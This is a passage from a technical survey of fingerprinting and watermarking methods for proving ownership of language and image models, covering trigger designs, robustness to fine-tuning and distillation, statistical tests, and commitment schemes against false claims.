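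Models trained without the varied system prompts lost the fingerprint completely under some instructions, such as one to talk like a pirate. In models trained with them, the probability of the secret answer stayed above 99% for random-token questions and averaged 82.8% for natural ones. Rewording the input lowered detection from 99% to 79%. Rewording every output lowered it to two answers out of ten, which is the number the owner needs. When Russinovich and colleagues changed the system prompt, the secret answers leaked into replies to other questions in fewer than 1% of cases.

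Before the training, the test models gave any particular secret answer less than once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, an independent model would get two out of ten right about once in 22,000 tests.

That figure assumes an honest claimant. Russinovich and colleagues consider forgery infeasible because the chance of guessing all ten answers is $(1/256)^{10}$, but a claim needs only two correct answers. A dishonest claimant could ask somebody else's model ten questions, include the opening words of its replies in the list of 256, and shuffle the list until the hash matches two of the replies. About one shuffle in 1,500 would work, so a computer could find one in seconds. A judge would have to insist on a dated commitment to the questions and the list, made before outsiders could query the model.

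### A style, a cue and a secret code

*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reply "I AM A LIVE" when a question meets two conditions. The question must have a certain style, such as program code or Shakespearean prose, and its wording must contain a hidden cue. In one code example, the cue is a variable named "fp_D98904". The 3,000 training examples also include questions with only the style, only the cue, or neither, all with normal replies. The partial matches train the model to require both conditions.

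Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested three models on a mixture of triggers from the training data and unseen triggers with the same structure but different words. They report only one hit rate for the mixture, which was 100% on all three models. The models therefore missed none of the unseen triggers, so they had learned the rule at least well enough to handle the new wording in the test.

A single hit rate covering both training and unseen triggers is less helpful once it falls. After fine-tuning on 5,000 general instructions from the public Dolly collection, the Mistral model had a hit rate of 76% for the Shakespearean fingerprint and 34% for the code fingerprint. If half of the triggers were unseen, 76% could mean that the model still answered every training trigger but only 52% of the new ones, or that its hit rate had fallen equally on both. An owner who wanted to test a suspect model with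 new triggers would need to know which had happened.

Unrelated models never gave the target response, as one would expect for such an odd sentence. The fingerprinted model gave it three times on 10,000 ordinary prompts. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would send "I AM A LIVE" about 300 times a day. Ordinary prompts contain little Shakespearean prose, so the rate might be higher for requests such as help with a sonnet.

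*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates its family of questions with a secret encoder, a small neural network. A registration authority draws a random key and uses it to set the encoder's weights, which then stay fixed. The encoder turns a short text, such as a news item, into a string of hexadecimal characters, and the owner fine-tunes the language model to turn such strings back into the original texts. In a dispute, a judge encodes a text, sends the string to the suspect model, and checks how closely the reply matches the text. The judge uses a different text for each dispute.

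Xiong and colleagues report a 100% hit rate on 12 models, and the rate was still 100% on the four models that they fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. Strings made with a wrong key never worked, even when the key differed from the right one in a single place. But the authority assigns the texts before training, and the judge chooses from the same collection. The model has therefore already been trained on any text that is new to the thief, so the 100% is a hit rate on training triggers.

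Another experiment by Xiong and colleagues gives indirect evidence that the model does more than memorise. When they replaced their encoder with AES, a standard cipher, the hit rate was 0% to 2% after the same amount of training. Their encoder is a linear function that gives similar texts similar codes, whereas AES gives them unrelated codes. A model that only stored pairs should have learned both, so it probably used some of the encoder's structure. Testing the model on queries made from texts outside the collection would settle this.

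A learnable code may also be easier to break. Anyone with enough pairs of texts and strings can work out a linear function, and a thief who has the weights can produce pairs by feeding strings to the model. Xiong and colleagues argue only that a few observations reveal nothing useful.

### Any question on a subject

*The Shape of Ownership* avoids unusual queries, such as hexadecimal strings or requests for Shakespearean prose with a hidden cue, by using a whole subject as the trigger. Its method, PROSE, puts the owner's mark in the structure of a reply's last sentence. It relies on Abstract Meaning Representation, which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph of actions and the things involved in them. Software then replaces the particular words, names and numbers with placeholders, leaving only the relations. For example, "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The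 result comes to 42 after the values are added" have the same structure.

The owner picks four structures for a subject, and a second language model writes replies that each end with one of them. Software discards any reply whose ending doesn't fit. The owner then trains their model on 500 of the remaining replies and 500 ordinary ones. After training, every question on the subject is a trigger input, and the model's reply can still be correct.

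On 100 mathematics questions kept out of training, three fingerprinted models used the private structures in 96% to 100% of replies. The same models without a fingerprint never did. On medical questions, the fingerprinted models used them in 94% to 96% of replies, but models without a fingerprint also did so in 6% to 10%, because doctors and chatbots often phrase a diagnosis in similar ways. An owner can still tell the two groups apart easily, but the pass mark of 22 out of 100 came from the mathematics results, and a test on medical questions would need a higher one.

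The fingerprint rarely appeared outside its subject. One mathematics model showed no sign of it in 500 questions from five other benchmarks. On general instructions, the false activation rate was 0% to 1% in nearly every test, but it rose to 3% and 8% in two models whose system prompt included instructions to think step by step and finish with a concise sentence. The second instruction probably made the endings look more like mathematical conclusions.

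Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, also use a subject as the trigger, but with a green-list watermark as the response. They distil the watermark into the model's French replies and train the model to write everything else as before. Let $\theta_0$ be the original model and $\theta$ the fingerprinted one. On text outside French, they penalise

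$$\sum_{t}\max\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})-p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),\,0\big)$$

which adds up, over the tokens, every probability that has risen above its original value. Only rises count, because a green list works by making unlikely tokens likelier. The penalty is zero only if the model's probabilities haven't changed at all.

To test a suspect model, the owner asks 1,000 questions in French and counts the green tokens in all the replies together. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues detected the fingerprint under all 25 deployment conditions and all five targeted attacks they tried, though scores on a French benchmark fell by one to three points. They advise choosing a subject where the next word is hard to predict. *The Shape of Ownership* tested the method on school mathematics, where it worked on only one of three models, and had to switch to another collection of mathematical texts.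 Short calculations may offer too few choices of wording.

A family can also depend on the course of a conversation. In *CTCC* (2025), the trigger is a relation between messages, such as a contrast between an earlier message and a later one. Its reliability test used 300 held-out conversations, including 100 with the trigger and 100 that resembled those but should get a normal reply.

### Which fingerprints survive fine-tuning

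*The Shape of Ownership* compares several of these fingerprints on Qwen 2.5 3B after further training on four public datasets. The table shows how many queries received the target response. "Many fixed questions" is an older scheme with 1,024 memorised questions, each paired with a slightly unlikely answer.

| New training data | Chain & Hash, of 10 | Many fixed questions, of 1,024 | CTCC, of 95 | PROSE, of 100 |
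|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 1 | 0 | 95 | 99 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 1 | 0 | 95 | 98 |
| OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | 3 | 0 | 95 | 87 |
| WildChat (French conversations) | 6 | 0 | 95 | 99 |

Chain & Hash needs two matches, so it passed in two of the four cases. PROSE and CTCC passed in all four. Memorising more questions did not help, since the model answered 67% of the 1,024 correctly before the new training and none afterwards. PROSE lost most on mathematics, its own subject, because the new data changed how the model ends a calculation.

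The comparison is probably too harsh on Chain & Hash. The public release lacked the answer list and system prompts, so the researchers rebuilt both and trained on 192 examples per question. Their version answered only seven of the ten questions before any fine-tuning, whereas Russinovich and colleagues keep training until the model gives every secret answer with a probability of at least 90%. When Russinovich and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, the fingerprint survived fine-tuning on general instructions and then on medical conversations. A 99% chance of two matches usually required fewer than 40 rounds of questioning. The worst case was 270 rounds, with natural questions and a system prompt that made every reply begin with "ANSWER:".

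Xu, Zhao and colleagues agree with the harsher result. Fine-tuning on either of two datasets cut the hit rate of a version of Chain & Hash with natural questions from 90% to 0%. But Instructional Fingerprinting, an older scheme with rare tokens in its questions, kept a hit rate of 100%. In *The Shape of Ownership*, by contrast, no more than two of that scheme's eight questions still worked after fine-tuning. Fixed questions can evidently survive fine-tuning, but how well depends on the wording, the training and the amount of new data. PROSE and CTCC gave steadier results, though only one team has compared them on this test.

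A fingerprint based on a learned rule doesn't survive every change to the model. In *The Shape of Ownership*, pruning half of the weights reduced CTCC's hit rate to zero on the two smaller models, while Chain & Hash's hit rate stayed at 50% or higher. PROSE's hit rate was at least 64% on every model and subject.

The schemes differ more after distillation. The distilled students gave the fingerprint answer to none of the ten Chain & Hash questions. The PROSE fingerprint appeared in 57 of 100 replies when 5% of the copier's queries were mathematical, but in none when no queries were. A student therefore learns a fingerprint based on a family of questions only if the copier happens to ask about their subject.

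### Fresh queries and what they cost

An owner uses up ten fixed questions even faster than a set of abstract pictures. Chain & Hash hashes all the questions together, so the owner must show the whole set to prove that even one answer is correct. After a single public demonstration, the company running the model can block all ten. A service can block questions made of random tokens even before a demonstration, by filtering out anything that doesn't look like language.

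When a fingerprint uses a family of queries, the owner can write new ones at any time, but customers may also trigger the target response. How much this matters depends on the response. Few customers would accept "I AM A LIVE" as an answer, so DNF needs a narrow trigger. A French reply with a few more green tokens, or a calculation that ends in a certain kind of sentence, does no harm, so the trigger can be an entire language or subject. However, other models also produce these harmless responses, so the owner needs many queries to tell the difference, as the medical results for PROSE show.

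| Fingerprint | What the owner needs for a new query | Result on unseen queries | Measured false activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash | More training | None expected | Under 1% of other questions |
| DNF | A new text with the style and the cue | 100%, in a mixture with seen ones | 0.03% of ordinary prompts |
| iSeal | Another registered text and the key | No separate figure | 0% with wrong keys |
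| PROSE | Any question on the subject | 94% to 100% | 0% to 1% of general instructions, up to 8% with one system prompt |

Somebody who discovers the rule behind a family can attack every future query at once, just as seeing one "TEST" stamp reveals an image watermark. Xu, Zhao and colleagues searched for their fingerprint by starting prompts with single tokens from the vocabulary and watching for the secret answer. This exposed Instructional Fingerprinting every time and never exposed DNF. But the search only works if the searcher already knows the answer, so someone might still discover DNF by studying the model's replies to Shakespearean prompts. A service could block iSeal's queries by refusing long hexadecimal strings, which would inconvenience few customers. Queries for PROSE and the French watermark are harder to block because they are ordinary questions. *The Shape of Ownership* leaves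 open what happens if a thief learns the private structures and trains against them.

Xiong and colleagues tested a leak in which a thief learns one query and its answer during a lawsuit, and an accomplice trains another stolen copy to forget the pair. For earlier schemes, in which many questions shared one answer, the hit rate dropped sharply within a few rounds. For iSeal it was 99.8% afterwards, because forgetting one pair had almost no effect on the others.

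### Fingerprints that need no training

An owner who released a model without a fingerprint can still look for questions that it answers in an unusual way. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* starts from multiple-choice questions and searches for a short string of tokens that, placed before a question, makes the owner's model switch to a target answer it would otherwise almost never choose. With 20 such questions for each of four models, modified versions of the owner's model gave the target answer 43% to 68% of the time on average, and independent models 10% to 31%. The rate for independent models is much higher than with a trained fingerprint, because there are only four possible answers and some strings also mislead other models. A modified version still outscored an independent model in 98.6% of comparisons on average. Hu, Jiang and colleagues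 (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, instead search for prompts that make the model slightly prefer one randomly chosen word to another. They tested about 700 modified versions of five models and report high detection rates with almost no false positives. After a theft, the owner can make more queries of either kind to replace any that leak, at about 20 minutes each for the multiple-choice version. Fine-tuning a stolen model on half of the multiple-choice questions could remove the target answers to those, but most of the others still worked. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the same search, though, so a match suggests which model the suspect came from but doesn't show who built that model.

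## Verifying ownership with held-out queries

An owner who gets the target responses from a suspect model still has to convince a third party, such as a judge, that copying explains them. An independent model may have given the responses by luck, or the owner may have picked the key after studying the suspect model's answers. A statistical test deals with luck. To show that the key wasn't picked afterwards, the owner has to follow a fixed order of steps and leave records that nobody can change later.

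### The order of the steps

For a pattern watermark, the secret key consists of the pattern and its target response. A sound test goes like this:

1. Before releasing the model, the owner draws the key at random and lodges a sealed, dated record of it.
2. Before anyone queries the suspect model, the judge decides how many queries to send and how small the p-value must be.
3. The judge measures the background rate by running marked queries on independent models.
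4. The judge picks photographs that the owner never used in training, and the owner's procedure turns them into trigger inputs.
5. The judge sends these held-out queries to the suspect model and counts the hits.
6. The judge computes the p-value.

An owner who sends queries one at a time and stops as soon as the p-value is low enough will eventually succeed, even against an independent model. An owner who picks the photographs can drop the ones that didn't show the watermark. The judge therefore sets the number of queries and chooses the photographs.

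Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, add that the judge should use one threshold for all claims and set it before receiving any. They describe three ways to set a hit-rate threshold. The judge can take the highest rate found among independent models, but another independent model may exceed it. The judge can make copies of a watermarked model by extraction and take the lowest rate among them, but a thief can evade this threshold by weakening the watermark a little more. Or the judge can average over both groups, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible in practice.

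The choice of independent models matters as much as the threshold. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that compares image generators and needs access to their weights. The reference models must not have trained on the owner's private evidence, must have no connection with the owner's model, and must be compatible with the test.

The independent models used for comparison should also have learned a similar task from similar data, or the test may mistake ordinary resemblance for copying. In *SWAP*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two soft prompts, small sets of learned numbers that adapt a large image-and-text model to a task, on separate pictures from the same photo collection. They then applied three published tests that look for similar behaviour and need no watermark. All three identified one prompt as a copy of the other, and one test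 gave p-values of about $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. Such p-values are only as reliable as the test's assumptions about how an innocent model behaves, and two models that learn the same task from the same kind of photographs will naturally behave alike.

### Counting the hits

Suppose an independent model has a probability $b$ of giving the target response to each query, and that the queries are independent of one another. The probability of at least $h$ hits in $n$ queries is then

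$$p=\sum_{k=h}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,b^{k}(1-b)^{n-k}$$

With 100 queries and a background rate of 10%, an independent model should score about ten hits.

| Hits out of 100 | p-value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.002 |
| 25 | 0.000013 |
| 30 | 0.00000002 |

Fifteen hits would be weak evidence, since about one in 14 independent models would get at least that many. For 25 hits, the figure is roughly one in 76,000. A suspect model can therefore miss three quarters of the queries and still give strong evidence, which helps the owner when the watermark only partly survives extraction or fine-tuning.

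The p-value depends strongly on the background rate. If the true rate were 15% instead of 10%, the p-value for 25 hits would be 0.006, more than 400 times larger. A judge who has measured the rate on only a few models should therefore assume a rate somewhat higher than the measured one.

### How many queries it takes

The number of queries needed to verify ownership rises steeply as the hit rate approaches the background rate. Jia and colleagues calculated this number for their entangled watermarks, using a t-test at 95% confidence and a background rate equal to chance. For hit rates above 23%, 30 queries were enough, which was also the smallest number for which they trusted their approximation. Their weakest copy, on CIFAR-10, had a hit rate of 18.74% and needed just under 100 queries. The 18.74% already had the background rate subtracted, so the copy's raw hit rate was probably higher and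 the number of queries it needed was probably lower.

A test at 95% confidence accuses one innocent model in 20, which is too many for a serious claim. The next table therefore requires a p-value below 0.001 and a 95% chance that a real copy passes. It again assumes a background rate of 10%.

| Suspect model's hit rate | Queries needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 50% | 26 |
| 30% | 85 |
| 20% | 280 |
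| 15% | 1,000 |
| 12% | 5,500 |
| 11% | 21,000 |

The excess of hits over the background grows in proportion to $n$, but the random variation in the count grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so halving the gap between the hit rate and the background rate roughly quadruples the number of queries needed. The last rows are hardly usable in practice, because to tell 11% from 10% the judge would need to know the background rate to a small fraction of a percentage point.

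For a memorised key, the owner has to settle the number of triggers before training, and the minimum follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Let $|T|$ be the number of triggers, $L$ the number of labels and $\epsilon$ the share of triggers that the model may miss. An independent model matches each random label with probability $1/L$. To pass by luck, it must match a share of at least $1-\epsilon$, which exceeds the expected share by $1-\epsilon-1/L$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such an excess:

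$$\Pr[\text{lucky pass}]\;\le\;e^{-2|T|\,(1-\epsilon-1/L)^2}$$

Requiring the right side to be at most $2^{-n}$, where $n$ now sets how small the risk must be, and taking logarithms gives the formula used earlier for the abstract pictures, $|T|\ge n\ln 2/\big(2(1-\epsilon-1/L)^2\big)$. For $n=40$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $L=10$, the formula gives 22 triggers, though 15 are enough if the binomial probabilities are summed exactly. If the owner expects damage to the watermark and allows for half the triggers to miss, the formula gives 87, so a set of 100 abstract pictures would be enough for only one demonstration.

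Adi and colleagues print a different bound, $|T|>n\ln 2/(\frac{1}{|L|}+\epsilon-1)$, where $|L|$ is their symbol for the number of labels. Its denominator is negative whenever $\epsilon$ is small, and for the same values the bound is about −35, which even a set with one picture would satisfy. This looks like an algebra error. It doesn't affect their experiments, because their sets of 100 are well above the corrected minimum.

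### A hundred queries can test a single rule

All of these calculations assume that each query is separate evidence. Random labels guarantee this because the owner draws each one without regard to any model, so an independent model's match on one trigger doesn't make a match on the next more likely. *Data Taggants* (2024), a method for marking datasets, uses this to get an exact p-value. It counts a hit when the right label is among the model's $k$ most likely answers, so the background rate is $k$ divided by the number of labels and doesn't have to be measured. With 1,000 classes and $k=10$, the rate is 1%, and the probability that an independent model gets at least ten hits out of 100 is less than one in ten million.

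With a pattern watermark, the queries all carry the same pattern and have the same target response, so they test one rule even though the photographs differ. In an example from Jia and colleagues, an owner marks handwritten 1s with a horizontal line near the top and chooses "7" as the target response, which makes the marked digits look like 7s. An independent model would label nearly all of them 7, and sending more marked 1s would only add more false evidence.

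That mistake is easy to catch because it would affect almost every independent model, but a rarer reaction is harder to find. Suppose that one independent model in 100 links the owner's pattern with the target class and gives the target response to 90% of marked photographs, while the other 99 never do. The average background rate is then 0.9%. At that rate, the binomial probability of 90 hits out of 100 is below $10^{-170}$, yet one independent model in 100 would score about 90.

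*AutoMark* (2026), which tests watermarks for machine-written text, uses a bound that separates the two kinds of risk. Applied to this case, it is

$$\Pr[\text{false alarm}]\;\le\;\pi+(1-\pi)\,r$$

Here $\pi$ is the chance that the key and the model are a bad match, meaning that the model reacts to the key for reasons unrelated to copying, and $r$ is the binomial probability for all other cases. More queries make $r$ as small as the owner likes but leave $\pi$ unchanged. In the example, the false-alarm risk stays at about 1% whether the judge sends 100 queries or a million.

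Estimating $\pi$ by testing independent models takes more models than most people could train. If none of 20 independent models triggers a false alarm, $\pi$ could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a value above 1% would take 299 models with no false alarms. For a large language model, even one extra training run would be too expensive.

### Trying the keys that the owner didn't draw

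Keeping the suspect model and changing the key takes much less computation. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) analysed this approach for a related problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, where an author wants to prove that a company trained a model on a particular text. Many researchers had estimated the false alarm rate by running a test on other texts that the model couldn't have seen. Zhang, Das and colleagues use a small example to show why this can fail. Suppose a model trained without the author's text has a 50% chance of predicting that text suspiciously well, and never predicts any other text that well. The test would accuse an innocent company half the time, but trials on other texts would produce no false alarms.

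They propose that the author should add something random to the text before publishing it, such as a nine-digit number. Afterwards the author ranks all the possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possibilities and the true number comes among the top $k$, then

$$\Pr[\text{false alarm}]\;\le\;\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

For any fixed model, at most $k$ members of $\mathcal{X}$ can be in the top $k$. So if the author drew the number uniformly from $\mathcal{X}$ and the model never had access to it, the chance that it is one of those $k$ is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. This holds for any such model, however strange, because the randomness comes from the author's draw rather than from training.

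The same reasoning works for a pattern watermark. Suppose the owner's procedure can produce 1,000 different patterns and the owner drew one of them at random. The judge tests the suspect model on photographs marked with each of the 1,000 patterns. If the judge accepts the ownership claim only when the owner's pattern gets the highest hit rate, the probability of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, even if some independent models react to some patterns. With 100 photographs per pattern, this takes 100,000 queries. Reducing the risk further takes more patterns and therefore more queries.

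An owner who chose the pattern by hand, such as the word "TEST", can't use the ranking test, because without a random draw there is no fair set of alternatives to compare the pattern with. A marked network may also respond to patterns other than the one it learned. If some of the alternatives do as well as the true pattern, the owner's rank falls and the test may miss a genuine copy. This doesn't make the test more likely to flag a model that wasn't copied.

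In a token watermark, the hash of the key and the preceding tokens serves as the random draw, so the owner can calculate the background rate from theory, as long as they count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once.

In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) carried out the comparison over keys on a large scale. Their watermark is for spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons accumulate input and send a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The key consists of 64 pairs of a neuron and a moment, with a random bit for each pair. In the watermarked network, each neuron's total at the chosen moment is on the side of the threshold that matches the bit. Reading these bits requires the network's weights, but the same statistics apply to queries.

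The researchers first tested about 6,000 random keys to choose a threshold. The best match for a wrong key was 50 bits out of 64, so they set the threshold at 51. They then tried 30,000 new random keys on each of 21 networks, of which 20 carried other keys and one carried none. No random key passed, which puts the false-alarm rate below 0.01% at 95% confidence. They counted false alarms per key, so that testing each key on 21 networks didn't inflate the sample size. All 20 genuine keys passed, including 15 that were not used to choose the threshold.

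Because the bits are random, the theoretical figure is even smaller, and a random key should match an unrelated network on 51 or more bits about once in a million tries. The experiment mostly confirms that the key generator and the test work as intended.

Counting queries can overstate the evidence in a test like *SWAP*'s, where the watermark is the order in which a model ranks several extra classes that the owner made up. The test compares the suspect model's order with the owner's on many photographs. An independent model that happened to match the owner's order on one photograph might well match it on the others, so the photographs aren't separate evidence. Eight extra classes have 40,320 possible orders. If the owner drew one at random, the probability of matching the whole order by chance is about one in 40,000, however many photographs the judge uses.

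### Sealing the key before the dispute

The judge has to know that the owner drew the key before having any chance to fit it to the suspect model. Cryptographers solve this with a commitment. The owner hashes the key together with a long random string and publishes the resulting number. Nobody can work out the key from the number, and the owner can't later find a different key that produces it. During a dispute, the owner reveals the key and the random string, and the judge checks that they hash to the published number.

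Adi and colleagues commit separately to each picture and each label. They recommend publishing the commitments on a time-stamped bulletin board, such as a blockchain, before the owner first uses the key for verification. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and found that most don't explicitly ask for a timestamp, and some don't mention commitments at all.

Riaño and colleagues show what can happen without one. On a smaller network that carried no watermark, an honest random key matched 20 of 32 bits in the network's ordinary output, below the pass mark of 22. They then acted as a dishonest claimant who inspects the network first and builds a key to fit it. Optimising only the secret input left the output match at 20 bits, and fitting only the internal part of the key gave a match of 16, the number expected by chance. Once the claimant could also choose which pairs of output tokens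 to compare, both the output match and the internal read rose to 32 out of 32.

A judge who treated that key as random would calculate a p-value of $2^{-32}$, or about one in four billion, even though the network had no watermark and the claimant hadn't altered it. The p-value is valid only if the key was drawn in advance rather than chosen to fit the network.

Riaño and colleagues therefore require the owner to publish

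$$c=H\big(\text{tag}\,\|\,K\,\|\,\mathit{id}_o\,\|\,\mathit{id}_r\,\|\,h_M\big)$$

before releasing the network. $H$ is a hash function, $K$ the key, $\mathit{id}_o$ the owner and $\mathit{id}_r$ the release. The last item, $h_M$, is a hash of the watermarked network's own file, so the owner can't attach an old commitment to a different network. A claimant who fits a key to a published model can only commit to it after the publication, and the dates show this. The same check settles a dispute in which the accused party presents a counterfeit pattern, provided that the owner committed to the true one first.

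### Keys that a claimant prepares in advance

A timestamp doesn't stop someone who prepares a dishonest key early. Liu and colleagues' attack uses adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a network misclassify them. These pictures often cause the same errors in other networks, even ones the attacker has never seen. A dishonest claimant can make them on their own network and register them with the wrong labels as a trigger set. An independent model that a competitor later trains for the same task gives many of the registered answers.

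Liu and colleagues tested false ownership claims against five well-known schemes, using models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and against Amazon's Rekognition service. In realistic configurations, the claims succeeded against every scheme and model. The proof Adi and colleagues used to argue that nobody could prepare a winning key in advance assumes that a model misclassifies the claimant's pictures no more often than pictures in general. Adversarial examples break that assumption because the claimant chooses pictures that are easy to misclassify.

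The weakness is that the claimant chooses the labels. Adi and colleagues ask the owner to draw them at random, but a judge who sees only the finished trigger set can't tell whether the owner did. A registry could fix this by publishing a random number after it receives the owner's commitment to the pictures. The labels would then come from a hash of the commitment and that number. The claimant couldn't control them, so an independent model with ten classes would match each label with a probability of 10%, even on an adversarial example. A registry could draw patterns in the same way. The owner would have to register before training, which takes little effort.

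Riaño and colleagues mention the risk that a claimant could also register many keys and later present only the one that fits. The judge can correct for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of keys the claimant has registered. With 25 hits out of 100 and a background rate of 10%, the p-value would be 0.000013 for a single key and 0.013 for a claimant with 1,000 keys. To make this correction, the judge needs a complete list of the claimant's registrations, including those under other names.

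### What each demonstration gives away

Anyone who learns the triggers during a successful ownership test can use them to train the model until the watermark is gone. Adi and colleagues don't consider this a problem when an honest judge keeps the triggers private. It becomes a problem when the owner has to convince the public, or when a thief with another copy of the model learns the triggers from the first case.

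Held-out queries help only while the trigger pattern stays secret. A thief who has seen one "TEST" stamp can add it to thousands of correctly labelled photographs and fine-tune the network on them until the watermark response disappears. An owner could train several patterns into the network and reveal one per dispute, though the network's capacity limits how many it can hold.

Even a private test exposes the queries to the suspect service's operator, because they run on the service's computers. The operator may keep a log, and 100 photographs with the same patch in the same corner would stand out. An owner can make the test queries harder to notice by mixing them with ordinary ones and spreading them over several accounts. The judge should also record the answers during the test, so that retraining the network later can't destroy the evidence.

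Cryptography can reduce what an audience learns. In the protocol that Adi and colleagues sketch for repeated claims, the owner proves that the suspect model gives the committed labels to the committed pictures without revealing either. A claimant could cheat by committing to ordinary photographs with their correct labels, which any good model would match, so the audience must also be sure that most of the labels are wrong. The owner therefore commits to extra pairs, for example 160 instead of 40. The audience picks about half at random for the owner to reveal, and the owner uses the rest for the proof. Each correctly labelled photograph has a 50% chance of being revealed, so a claimant who included many would almost certainly get caught.

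A hash of the commitments can replace the audience's random choice, so the owner has to open pairs only once for all future audiences. Adi and colleagues leave a practical version of the proof as an open problem. That version would also have to run on the suspect model itself, which a hostile operator has no reason to allow.

*ZeroMark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as *Domain Watermark*, describes a way to test for a pattern without sending it. The method starts from ordinary photographs and moves each one, by small changes, to the boundary where the network is about to switch to another label. It then estimates the direction in which the answer changes fastest by adding random noise to the boundary photograph many times and combining the noise according to the label each version gets. The service only has to return labels.

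In a watermarked network, the quickest way to push a photograph into the target class is often to add a little of the pattern. The estimated direction therefore tends to resemble the pattern at the target class's boundary, and much less so at the boundaries of other classes. Guo and colleagues measure the resemblance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. They subtract the average similarity to several random patterns, to correct for networks whose boundaries resemble patterns in general. They then use a t-test to compare the largest similarities for the target class with the largest for the other classes. They use only the largest because most of the target class's values overlap with the rest (74% in one example).

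The test covered four kinds of watermark and two photo collections. Networks trained on the marked data gave p-values of $10^{-12}$ or less. Unmarked networks, and networks marked with a different pattern, gave p-values of at least 0.74. The tiny p-values come from testing many photographs on one network, so they don't measure how many innocent networks the test would wrongly flag. The results for networks marked with other patterns are more useful for that, though they cover few networks.

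To check how much the queries revealed, Guo and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the queries and the marked photographs. For a small patch on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 64.3 when they sent the marked photographs, 18.1 for the boundary photographs and 15.9 for ordinary ones. They haven't proved that the pattern can't be recovered from the queries. Each test takes about 30 minutes on CIFAR-10, and the method works only for watermarks with a fixed target class. The owner still has to show the pattern to the judge, who needs it to check the commitment and compute the similarities. The method also doesn't stop a thief who has the weights from searching the network for patterns that produce the target response.

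A service can also block recognisable triggers before they reach the model. *BlockDoor* (Puah, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter for adversarially altered pictures, which cut the hit rate from 100% to 12% while lowering ordinary accuracy by only about 0.1 points.
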